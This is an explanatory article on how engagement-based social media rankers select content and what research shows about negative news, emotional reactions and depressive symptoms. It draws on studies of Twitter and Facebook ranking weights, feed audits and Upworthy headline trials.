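# Engagement-based recommender systems and user wellbeing: negative news, signs of depression and the question of cause

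## Recommender systems, engagement and measures of wellbeing

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees in a social media feed, a news app, a video service or an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query, so it can show people news of events they have not heard of and could not search for. Most large social platforms use a recommender (also known as a ranker), and most rankers put the items a user will probably click, watch, share or comment on near the top. Researchers have asked whether this ordering shows people more negative news and whether it is associated with signs of depression in their posts. If it is, a harder question is whether the feed makes people unwell or responds to a mood they already had.

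### Engagement and the ranked feed

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis whose authors include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, defines it more narrowly as the set of things users do in the ordinary course of using a platform that somebody believes to correlate with value to the user, the company or another party. This excludes answers to survey questions. The belief may also be wrong. A person may spend ninety seconds on an article because it is good, confusing or frightening, and the log records only the time. Stray and colleagues point out that a company that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied older users are if they read slowly.

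Companies that sell advertising have a reason to optimize for engagement, because they earn money when people see or click on ads, and a user who stays for forty minutes scrolls past more ads than one who stays for ten. Engagement is also easy to measure, since every session produces data on it, while surveys reach a tiny fraction of users. But engagement is not always closely tied to revenue. Many companies use separate recommenders for content and ads, with different objectives, and subscription services care mainly about whether customers renew. A post's score also usually combines predicted engagement with other signals, such as the credibility of the source.

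A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without predicting engagement. Its content depends on whom the user follows, how often those accounts post and when the user opens the app. Engagement-based ranking changes the order and, on many platforms, adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Switching from one feed to the other therefore changes several things at once, often including how much time people spend on the platform. A chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline, because someone who follows many news outlets will still see a lot of bad news.

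### Measuring how people feel

Studies of feeds use the word "wellbeing" for different measurements. Momentary mood is the shortest-lived of these. To measure it, OECD (2025), in its guidelines for national statistical offices, recommends that people keep a diary of their day and rate each episode from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Life satisfaction is a considered judgement about one's life as a whole, and the guidelines tell interviewers that the question is not about the respondent's current emotional state. A feed could easily worsen someone's mood for an evening without changing their life satisfaction.

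The PHQ-8, GAD-7 and WHO-5 are questionnaires about the past two weeks. Respondents report how often they have been bothered by eight symptoms of depression on the PHQ-8 and seven signs of anxiety on the GAD-7, and how often they have experienced five positive states on the WHO-5. The OECD's *Measuring Population Mental Health* (2023) prints all three in full. PHQ-8 and GAD-7 items are scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). WHO-5 items are scored from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by four to give a score out of 100. Higher scores are worse on the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 but better on the WHO-5.

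| Measure | Sample item | Period | Range | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" | The moment | −3 to +3 | None |
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | "These days" | 0 to 10 | 4 or below (low) |
| PHQ-8 | "Feeling down, depressed or hopeless" | Two weeks | 0 to 24 | 10 or above |
| GAD-7 | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" | Two weeks | 0 to 21 | 10 or above |
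| WHO-5 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Two weeks | 0 to 100 | Below 50 |

The cut-offs show when a closer look is worthwhile. WHO (2024) describes a WHO-5 score below 50 as grounds for further assessment, and the *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, a manual for clinicians, calls a score of 10 on the GAD-7 or PHQ-9 a "yellow flag". The PHQ-9 is the PHQ-8 plus a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, and both use the same cut-offs.

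### Low mood, depressive symptoms, depression

Low mood is a passing state. The OECD guidelines describe negative emotions as a normal and healthy part of life, and say that their persistence suggests a risk of illness. This is why symptom questionnaires cover two weeks. An experiment that shows people sad headlines and finds them sadder ten minutes later has measured mood, and further evidence is needed to show an effect on symptoms.

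The PHQ-8 measures depressive symptoms, and a person can have several of these without being depressed. For example, the parent of a newborn might sleep badly and feel tired nearly every day, and eat poorly and struggle to concentrate on more than half the days. That parent would score 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 and reach the cut-off without reporting any sadness. A stricter way of scoring the same answers would exclude this case because it requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Most studies of social media use the total score or the simple cut-off.

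A questionnaire score alone is not enough to diagnose depression. According to the *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, a clinician must first rule out normal bereavement, a history of mania, and physical illness or drugs as the cause. For research, the OECD treats the structured interview as the gold standard. In this type of interview, a trained interviewer works through the diagnostic criteria with scripted questions.

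Many people who screen positive for depression do not have the clinical condition. Walther, Junker and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023*, cite a meta-analysis that compared the PHQ-8 questionnaire with diagnostic interviews. At a cut-off of 10, the questionnaire identified 86% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 86% of those without it. In a group of 1,000 people, 80 of whom have major depression, it would flag about 69 of the 80 and about 129 of the other 920. Only about a third of the people flagged would have major depression. When a study reports that some kind of feed "raises depression", readers therefore need to know whether it means a diagnosis, a score of 10 or more, or a slightly higher average score. Software that looks for signs of depression in people's posts is even further from a diagnosis,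 because it detects features of language that are statistically associated with the condition.

### Effects in standard deviations

Because the scales have different ranges, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD means the average moved by a tenth of that spread.

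*Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) reports an average score of 16.89 out of 25, with an SD of 5.74, for a representative sample of 2,515 people in Germany. With that SD, an improvement of 0.1 SD is 0.1 × 5.74 = 0.57 points, or about 2.3 points on the 100-point scale. The average would rise by about this much if slightly more than half of the people moved up one step on one of the five statements, for example from feeling calm and relaxed "less than half of the time" to "more than half of the time", and nothing else changed.

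An effect of 0.1 SD is small for an individual. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, which draws on trials with depressed patients, found that those who felt slightly better had improved by about 2 points more on the PHQ-9 than those who felt the same, a gap of around 0.6 SD. (The comparison is rough, because the SD there describes how much patients' scores changed over time.) An average effect of 0.1 SD could come from everybody shifting by 0.1 SD, or from one person in ten shifting by a whole SD while the rest don't change, and these cases call for quite different responses from a platform.

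Symptom scales also have a floor. *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* reports German norms in which 41% of people score zero. No change to a feed can lower their score, so a study of healthy adults may find no improvement on the PHQ-8 but still find one on a mood rating or the WHO-5.

### Four explanations for a link

Suppose a survey finds that people whose feeds contain more negative news also score higher on the PHQ-8. At least four explanations fit this result, and they differ in what they imply would happen if the platform changed its ranker.

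One possible explanation is an exposure effect, in which the content affects the reader's wellbeing. For example, a man in good spirits opens an app for the football. The ranker fills a third of his feed with crime reports because he once watched one to the end, and after some weeks he is anxious and sleeps badly. If this explanation is right, showing fewer crime reports should reduce symptoms, with the largest reductions among the people whose feeds change most.

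Selection is the reverse case, in which a user's mood shapes the feed. For example, a woman whose relationship has ended lies awake watching videos about heartbreak, and the ranker, which relies only on her behaviour, shows her more of them. A different ranker would make her feed more cheerful but would not change her symptoms.

Exposure and selection can also reinforce each other. The woman watches because she is low, the videos make her lower, she watches longer, and the share of such videos in her feed grows. Changing the ranker should then help, but the benefit would build up over weeks and go mainly to people who were already struggling. A five-day experiment on average users could miss it entirely.

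The remaining possibility is a common cause, an event that both makes the feed more negative and worsens people's mood. A war, for example, fills the news and frightens people for reasons unrelated to their phones. Germany may offer an example. Walther and colleagues found that the share of adults there at or above the PHQ-8 cut-off rose from 7.5% in 2020 to 14.8% in 2023, a period of pandemic, war and inflation. They did not test what caused the rise, but a measure of negative news would have risen over the same years, whatever rankers were doing. If a common cause is responsible, changing the ranker changes the feed but does little for symptoms.

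Selection and common cause lead to the same expectation about a new ranker, so telling them apart requires other evidence. One kind is timing, since under selection a person's mood drops before their feed becomes more negative. Another is data on people who do not use the platform, since a common cause such as a war should worry them too. The explanations are probably all true at once, for different users or in different proportions, so the practical question is how large the effect of exposure is.

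### Research designs

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to different conditions, such as the usual feed or a chronological one. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including how depressed they were at the start and what is in the news. Any later difference in symptoms must come from the feed or from chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference that large.

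In a natural experiment, an event rather than the researchers determines whose feed changes. The event might be a law, a technical failure or a launch that reaches some towns before others. Researchers then compare the people whose feeds changed with those whose feeds did not. The comparison relies on the assumption that whether the event affected someone had nothing to do with their mental health beforehand.

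Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate the effect of a new feed that is introduced in some regions but not others. If the average PHQ-8 score rises from 5.0 to 5.8 in a region that got the feed and from 4.6 to 5.1 in a region that did not, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points. The regions may start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the new feed. Researchers cannot directly observe whether that is true.

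### Use, content and ranking

Whatever its design, a study's result depends on whether it varied use of the platform, the content or the ranking. Public debate tends to treat the effects of these as one question, as does much of the research. Stray and colleagues note that most wellbeing studies were not designed to separate the ranker's selections from everything else on social media, such as writing and sharing posts. They add that researchers have also found broadcast television habit-forming, even though it shows everyone the same thing.

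Negative content, engagement-based ranking and the platform as a whole can affect wellbeing differently. Negative content might lower mood while ranking makes no difference, because a chronological feed from the same accounts would be just as negative. Ranking might do harm without any negative content, if a stream of enjoyable videos keeps people up late. The platform might also be bad for some people because of cruel messages from classmates, which the ranking system didn't select.

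Studying the effects of platform use, content and ranking requires different comparisons. Researchers can study use by asking some people to quit and others to carry on, but quitting removes the ranking, the content and the time spent all at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. They can study content by showing people different posts for the same amount of time. To test ranking, they must keep people on the same platform and change how it orders posts.

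In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) describe their own analysis of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24, which found only a very weak link between time spent on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. This weighs somewhat against the idea that hours alone do much damage. But an analysis of time spent does not distinguish between kinds of content, so two teenagers who each spend three hours a day on the same app count as identical, even if one sees mostly dance videos and the other mostly posts about self-harm.

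## How a ranker built for engagement chooses posts

When someone opens a social media app, the ranker picks a few dozen posts from the thousands it could show, mostly by predicting what the user will do with each one. Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, calls engagement prediction the core of the algorithm, and the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in January 2026 ranks posts this way.

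### From candidates to a feed

A ranker starts with a pool of candidate posts. For its "For You" feed, X takes some candidates from the accounts a user follows and others from a worldwide collection of posts, which a separate model searches for likely matches.

For each candidate post, a model uses the user's past behaviour to estimate the probability that they will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes among the inputs. A predicted probability of 0.06 for a comment means about six expected comments for every hundred times the app shows a post like this one to a user like this one.

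The ranker then combines the separate predictions into one number:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The company chooses the weights. An action with a weight of 30 adds thirty times as much to the score as an equally likely action with a weight of 1. Unwelcome actions, such as clicking "not interested", can have negative weights. The ranker sorts the candidates by score, highest first.

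The app logs what the user does next, including scrolling past without stopping, and engineers use the logs to retrain the model, so its later predictions depend partly on how the user responded to earlier feeds. The logs cover only the posts that the ranker selected. If the ranker never shows a man gardening posts, the logs contain no evidence that he would have enjoyed them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranker's choice depends on the weights. Suppose the ranker has two candidates for a user, a photo from a relative and an alarming news post.

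| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 15 and 30 | Score with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative's photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Alarming news post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 |

With the unequal weights, the photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 15 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.65, and the news post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 15 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.85. With equal weights, the photo would rank first for the same user and posts. Much milder weights would also put the news first. If a share counts twice as much as a comment, the news post moves ahead once a comment is worth more than about 1.7 likes.

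The same weights can also produce different feeds for different people. For a grandmother who often comments on family photos, the predicted probability of a comment on this one might be 0.12. The photo would then score 2.15 and appear above the news in her feed.

The alarming post ranks higher because this user is more likely to comment on it and share it. The formula has no term for emotion. Researchers have used experiments with headlines to test whether alarming posts usually get more comments and shares than pleasant ones. If they do, the ranker will favour them even if no one at the company decided that it should.

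In *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023) simulated engagement-based ranking with artificial users whose habits they calibrated on French political tweets. These users were more likely to stop and read a message if it was negative. Compared with a chronological feed, rankers that learned to maximise sharing overexposed them to negative content, by up to 300% in some designs. That figure may not apply to commercial feeds, because two of the three rankers received a label saying whether each message was negative, and all three ranked by predicted sharing alone, whereas real platforms combine many signals.

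### What platforms have disclosed about their weights

Twitter published a set of ranking weights in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an analysis by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75. Twitter soon changed the weights. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply (half the earlier figure) and 0.005 for playing at least half of a video. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that negative feedback also had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking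 tweets they didn't want.

An action with a large weight may still add little to a tweet's score if the action is unlikely. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a tweet and a 0.05% chance of writing a reply that the author answers, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the reply adds 0.0375, even though the reply's weight is 150 times as large.

The 2026 release includes less information about the weights. It names the actions that X predicts, but Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* notes that it omits the exact ratios between the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* adds that the training data and the final model are missing. Researchers can therefore describe how X ranks posts but cannot calculate a particular post's score.

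Much of what the public knows about Facebook's weights comes from leaked documents. In January 2018 the company reorganised its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), describes an internal point system in which a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists a comment in the same month as worth 15 to 30 points, depending on its length.

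Facebook put the first version together in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN obtained. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before the launch. Facebook gave reactions extra points because choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like". Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company took this as a sign that the post had made a greater emotional impression. The angry face was one of these emojis, and it earned a post as many points as the "love" reaction did.

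Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users' wellbeing. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. The internal documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. After the change, time on the platform did fall, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Yet when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had become worse.

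Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal report in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Neither source is neutral, since the party was describing its own posts and the publishers who complained had often lost traffic. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion, warning that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. If they were right, the ranking affected what people wrote as well as what they saw, so even a chronological feed would have become more negative.

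Facebook revised the weights several times. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* says that Facebook cut the angry reaction from five times the value of a like to four times in 2018, and eventually to zero. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. As of September 2020, reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points.

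In spring 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting civic and health posts that it expected people to reshare in long chains. Staff proposed doing the same for other topics, but Zuckerberg said he would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the company's engagement measure. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

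### Why behaviour can mislead a ranker

Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Economists have often trusted choices more because survey answers may not predict what people do, although people also do things they later regret.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The host cannot tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest wanted more or was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

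Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive part, "system 1", and a deliberate part, "system 2", whose preferences count as the user's real ones. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

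A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, system 2 gains *v* − *W* per item. In the second, system 2 wants to leave but system 1 keeps going, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

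If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Putting in illustrative values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1 shows the platform's difficulty:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

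The last two feeds both double the time people spend, but the second is worth twice as much to the user as the original feed and the third is worth nothing. A platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If it makes the third feed even slightly harder to put down, the benefit becomes negative and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the day the user left.

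In the model, compulsive content can benefit users if the items that are hardest to put down are also more enjoyable. Engagement and benefit then rise together at first and diverge only later. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy but misreads their behaviour, so the problem can arise without a greedy company. The model generously assumes that users accurately judge whether a visit will be worth it, but people who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off. "Benefit" means whatever users value on reflection, so a low figure indicates regret or wasted time, and not necessarily low mood.

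Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell with a background in behavioural economics, has proposed an explanation more closely related to mental health. Rand and Hendrix (2025), in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, report that she began working on it after an eating disorder, during which Instagram kept showing her posts about food and exercise. She argues that a ranker cannot tell whether engagement comes from enjoyment or obsession, and that obsession produces the stronger signal. The ranker then shows the user more of the same, so exposure and selection reinforce each other. Firullo calls this a "cursed equilibrium", a term borrowed from game theory. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, a user's susceptibility to a given kind of content stays fixed.

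Firullo also argues that the posts may be harmless individually and that the harm comes from seeing dozens in a row. Moderators have no reason to remove a smoothie recipe or a video about abdominal exercises, because neither breaks a rule. She thinks companies cause this harm by accident, because happy users would come back and earn them more money. Her account is a hypothesis, though, and her main illustration is her own experience. Testing it would require data on the same people's feeds and symptoms over time.

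### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranker selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranker would have shown each person, and at the same moment the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without first seeing them in their feeds.

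For each tweet, participants reported which emotions they thought the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological tweets were a useful comparison because they reflected each person's own choice of accounts. If someone follows many angry people, both the chronological and the ranked tweets will be angry, so any difference between them must come from the ranker.

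| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Sadness expressed by author | +0.22 SD | |
| Anxiety expressed by author | +0.23 SD | |
| Anger felt by reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Sadness felt by reader | +0.09 SD | |
| Anxiety felt by reader | +0.12 SD | |
| Happiness felt by reader | +0.12 SD | |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

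The ranker selected much angrier tweets than the chronological timeline did, and readers felt angrier after reading them. Its effect on sadness, the emotion closest to depression, was much smaller, and readers also felt slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankers for whether users come back. Instead, all four emotions increased, which suggests that the ranker favoured emotional posts, especially angry ones.

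The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading them. To check whether readers' own politics had distorted their judgements of the tweets, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 to rate the same texts. Its ratings showed a similar pattern.

Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, however, users preferred the chronological selection. Stated and revealed preferences therefore differed mainly on politics, where the ranked tweets were angriest.

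Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, then put the ten highest-scoring tweets into a new feed. This feed was less partisan than the one Twitter's ranking produced. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' own feelings shifted in the same direction.

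Much of the drop in partisanship and hostility, however, came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. A feed that people say they want could therefore be calmer and more one-sided. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the experiment may understate what a platform with millions of posts could do.

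The audit's main limitation as evidence on wellbeing is that participants reported how they felt after each tweet, at a single point in time. The researchers did not measure depressive symptoms, and the effects are in SDs of the tweet ratings, so the 0.09 SD rise in sadness is not comparable with a 0.09 SD rise on the PHQ-8. Participants also rated every tweet, although they would have scrolled past many in ordinary use. On the other hand, the audit could not capture slower effects, such as people following angrier accounts because the ranker keeps recommending them.

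### Hiding toxic posts

If unpleasant posts keep people on a platform, removing them should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this in 2022 with 742 people who installed a browser extension without knowing the purpose of the study. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants, chosen at random. Software estimated the share of people who would call each text toxic, meaning roughly that it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion, and the extension hid any text for which that share was at least 30%. It hid about 7% of what the platforms would have shown, which cut the average toxicity score by 73%.

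Although toxic content by that definition drives people away, hiding it reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day (9%) and on YouTube by 0.6 minutes (7%). Time on Twitter did not change significantly. Facebook offered people in the hiding group 27% fewer adverts. They also opened fewer comment sections on Facebook and Twitter, but there was no clear change in how often they liked or posted things. Toxic content seems to attract people's attention more than their approval, and a ranker that counts viewing time and clicks will therefore show more of it.

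An overall index of engagement fell by only 0.054 SD, and the evidence for that drop weakens under a stricter calculation that accounts for each person's behaviour being similar from day to day. The result is more robust for Facebook alone. The extension hid posts only after the page had loaded, and the platforms' rankers did not react to it, so the experiment measured how people respond to toxic content, not what a retrained ranker would do.

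Participants made up for much of the lost time by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A company that hides toxic posts may therefore lose users' time to competitors without much reducing the total time those users spend on social media. Participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter relative to the average.

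A second experiment tested whether people value the posts they engage with, since less engagement does not by itself show that people were worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked 4,120 adults in the United States to copy out a post in either a toxic or a milder version. Those who got the toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, compared with an average of 34%. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for copying out 100 similar posts. If people valued what they clicked on, they should have accepted less for the toxic kind. Participants asked for $0.62 more after a hateful post than after its milder version, and there was no difference for posts with swearing.

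The $0.62 is weak evidence because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people from a pilot study. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than its mild version, but they found the post with swearing more entertaining than its mild version. The abstract that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026 still reports that toxicity triggers curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

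At the end of the six-week experiment, 384 of the 742 participants also answered questions about their wellbeing, and the researchers found no significant effect. With roughly 200 people in one group and 180 in the other, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.29 SD, but could easily have missed an improvement of 0.1 SD. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, registered a further trial of hiding toxic content, this time to study mental health.

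## Why negative news gets clicks and shares

A ranker that sorts posts by predicted engagement will favour bad news only if people engage with it more than with other news. One reason to expect that they do is negativity bias, the tendency to notice negative information more readily than positive information and to give it more weight. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, cite evidence of this bias in infants and in adults' fast, automatic reactions. One explanation is that people who learn of a danger can plan for it or avoid it.

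Much of the older evidence came from small British and American samples. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, by Soroka, Fournier and Nir, reports an experiment in 17 countries on six continents that measured people's bodily reactions to video news. Participants' heart rate variability and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) were higher on average during negative stories than during positive ones, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. The difference was not statistically significant in some countries, and individuals varied a great deal. PsyPost's *Negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* notes that nationality accounted for little of that variation.

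The variation matters because a ranker could learn to show cheerful stories to someone who prefers them, even if the average person prefers negative ones. Warren points out in an article for the British Psychological Society that bodily reactions are only one way to measure engagement. Rankers respond to clicks and shares, so evidence about which headlines people click and share is more relevant.

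### The Upworthy headline trials

Upworthy, an American website that became famous for clickbait, tested headlines on its visitors. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. Since every headline in a trial was for the same story, the story itself could not explain why one got more clicks than another.

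Robertson and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these trials, which ran between January 2013 and April 2015. They contained about 105,000 headline variations, which received 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions (an impression is one headline shown once to one visitor). Many trials varied only the picture, so the researchers analysed the 12,448 in which the wording differed. These contained 53,699 headlines, which received 2,778,124 clicks from more than 205 million impressions. A typical trial compared four headlines, and the average click rate was 1.39%.

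To measure tone, the researchers used a standard dictionary that lists 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "pretty". A ten-word headline with one word from each list scored 10% negative and 10% positive. If a word such as "not" came up to three words earlier, the software reversed the count, so "not happy" was negative. Their statistical model had this form:

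log-odds of a click = baseline for the story + *b*₁ × positive share + *b*₂ × negative share + controls

The baseline accounts for some stories attracting more clicks than others regardless of their headlines. The analysis also controls for the headline's length, its reading difficulty and Upworthy's age at the time of the trial.

In a headline of average length (15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, in relative terms. A 2.3% rise takes the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 impressions. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In a trial for a story about a little girl and some cartoons, a headline ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while one with the words "Incredibly Troubling" had a rate of 0.66%. Still, a small difference in predicted clicks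 can determine which of two similar posts comes first in many feeds.

Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, but its editors chose the words, so a headline with a negative word may also be more specific or more intriguing than the alternatives. The trials are therefore stronger evidence about whole headlines than about the negative words in them. On the other hand, the word counts matched human judgements of tone only moderately (a correlation of about 0.3), which would tend to make the effect of tone look smaller than it is.

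Different emotions had different effects on clicks, so "negative news gets more clicks" is too broad a summary, at least for this site. With a second dictionary, Robertson and colleagues found that an increase of one SD in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase lowered the odds by 0.9% for joyful words and 0.7% for fearful words. Angry words had no clear effect, although the data could not rule out a small one. Before they received the main dataset, the researchers had registered a prediction that fear and anger would attract clicks.

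Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, explains that it has a fault because Upworthy's servers had probably shown everyone one headline for a while and then switched to the next, instead of assigning visitors individually. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* reports that this may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, all from June 2013 to January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. The results also barely changed for another team, which had compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words raised the click rate.

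Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its visitors may have wanted cheerful stories more than most people do. Negative wording still attracted them. But the archive has no data on individuals, so researchers cannot tell how many visitors preferred cheerful stories.

### What news organisations post

The trials compared headlines for a given story, but news organisations also decide which stories to post. In *News source bias and sentiment on social media*, a 2024 Stanford study, Knutson, Hsu and colleagues collected 29.9 million Twitter posts by 182 American news sources from between 2011 and 2020. Software scored each post from 1 to 5 for positive emotion and separately for negative emotion. The researchers counted a score of 2 as low arousal and 3 or more as high arousal. Arousal means how stirred up a person feels, so anxiety is a high-arousal negative state and dullness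 a low-arousal one.

A post about an intruder shot dead with his own gun scored 4 for negative emotion. But the method is crude. A post saying American regulators planned stricter guidelines for releasing a covid vaccine counted as mildly negative, although many readers would have found it reassuring.

By this measure, 46.55% of the posts contained negative content and 25.90% contained positive content. High-arousal negative content appeared in 20.71% of posts. Ordinary American Twitter users, by contrast, post more positive than negative content.

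Raters from across the political spectrum had scored each source from −42 (extreme left) to +42 (extreme right). Sources far from the centre in either direction posted more high-arousal negative content than balanced ones. Knutson and colleagues put the gap between the most biased and the most balanced sources at about 11% of posts in their results and about 12% in their discussion. The gap widened over the decade, and their model implies that it grew by roughly 5 percentage points between 2011 and 2020 for a source 30 points from the centre.

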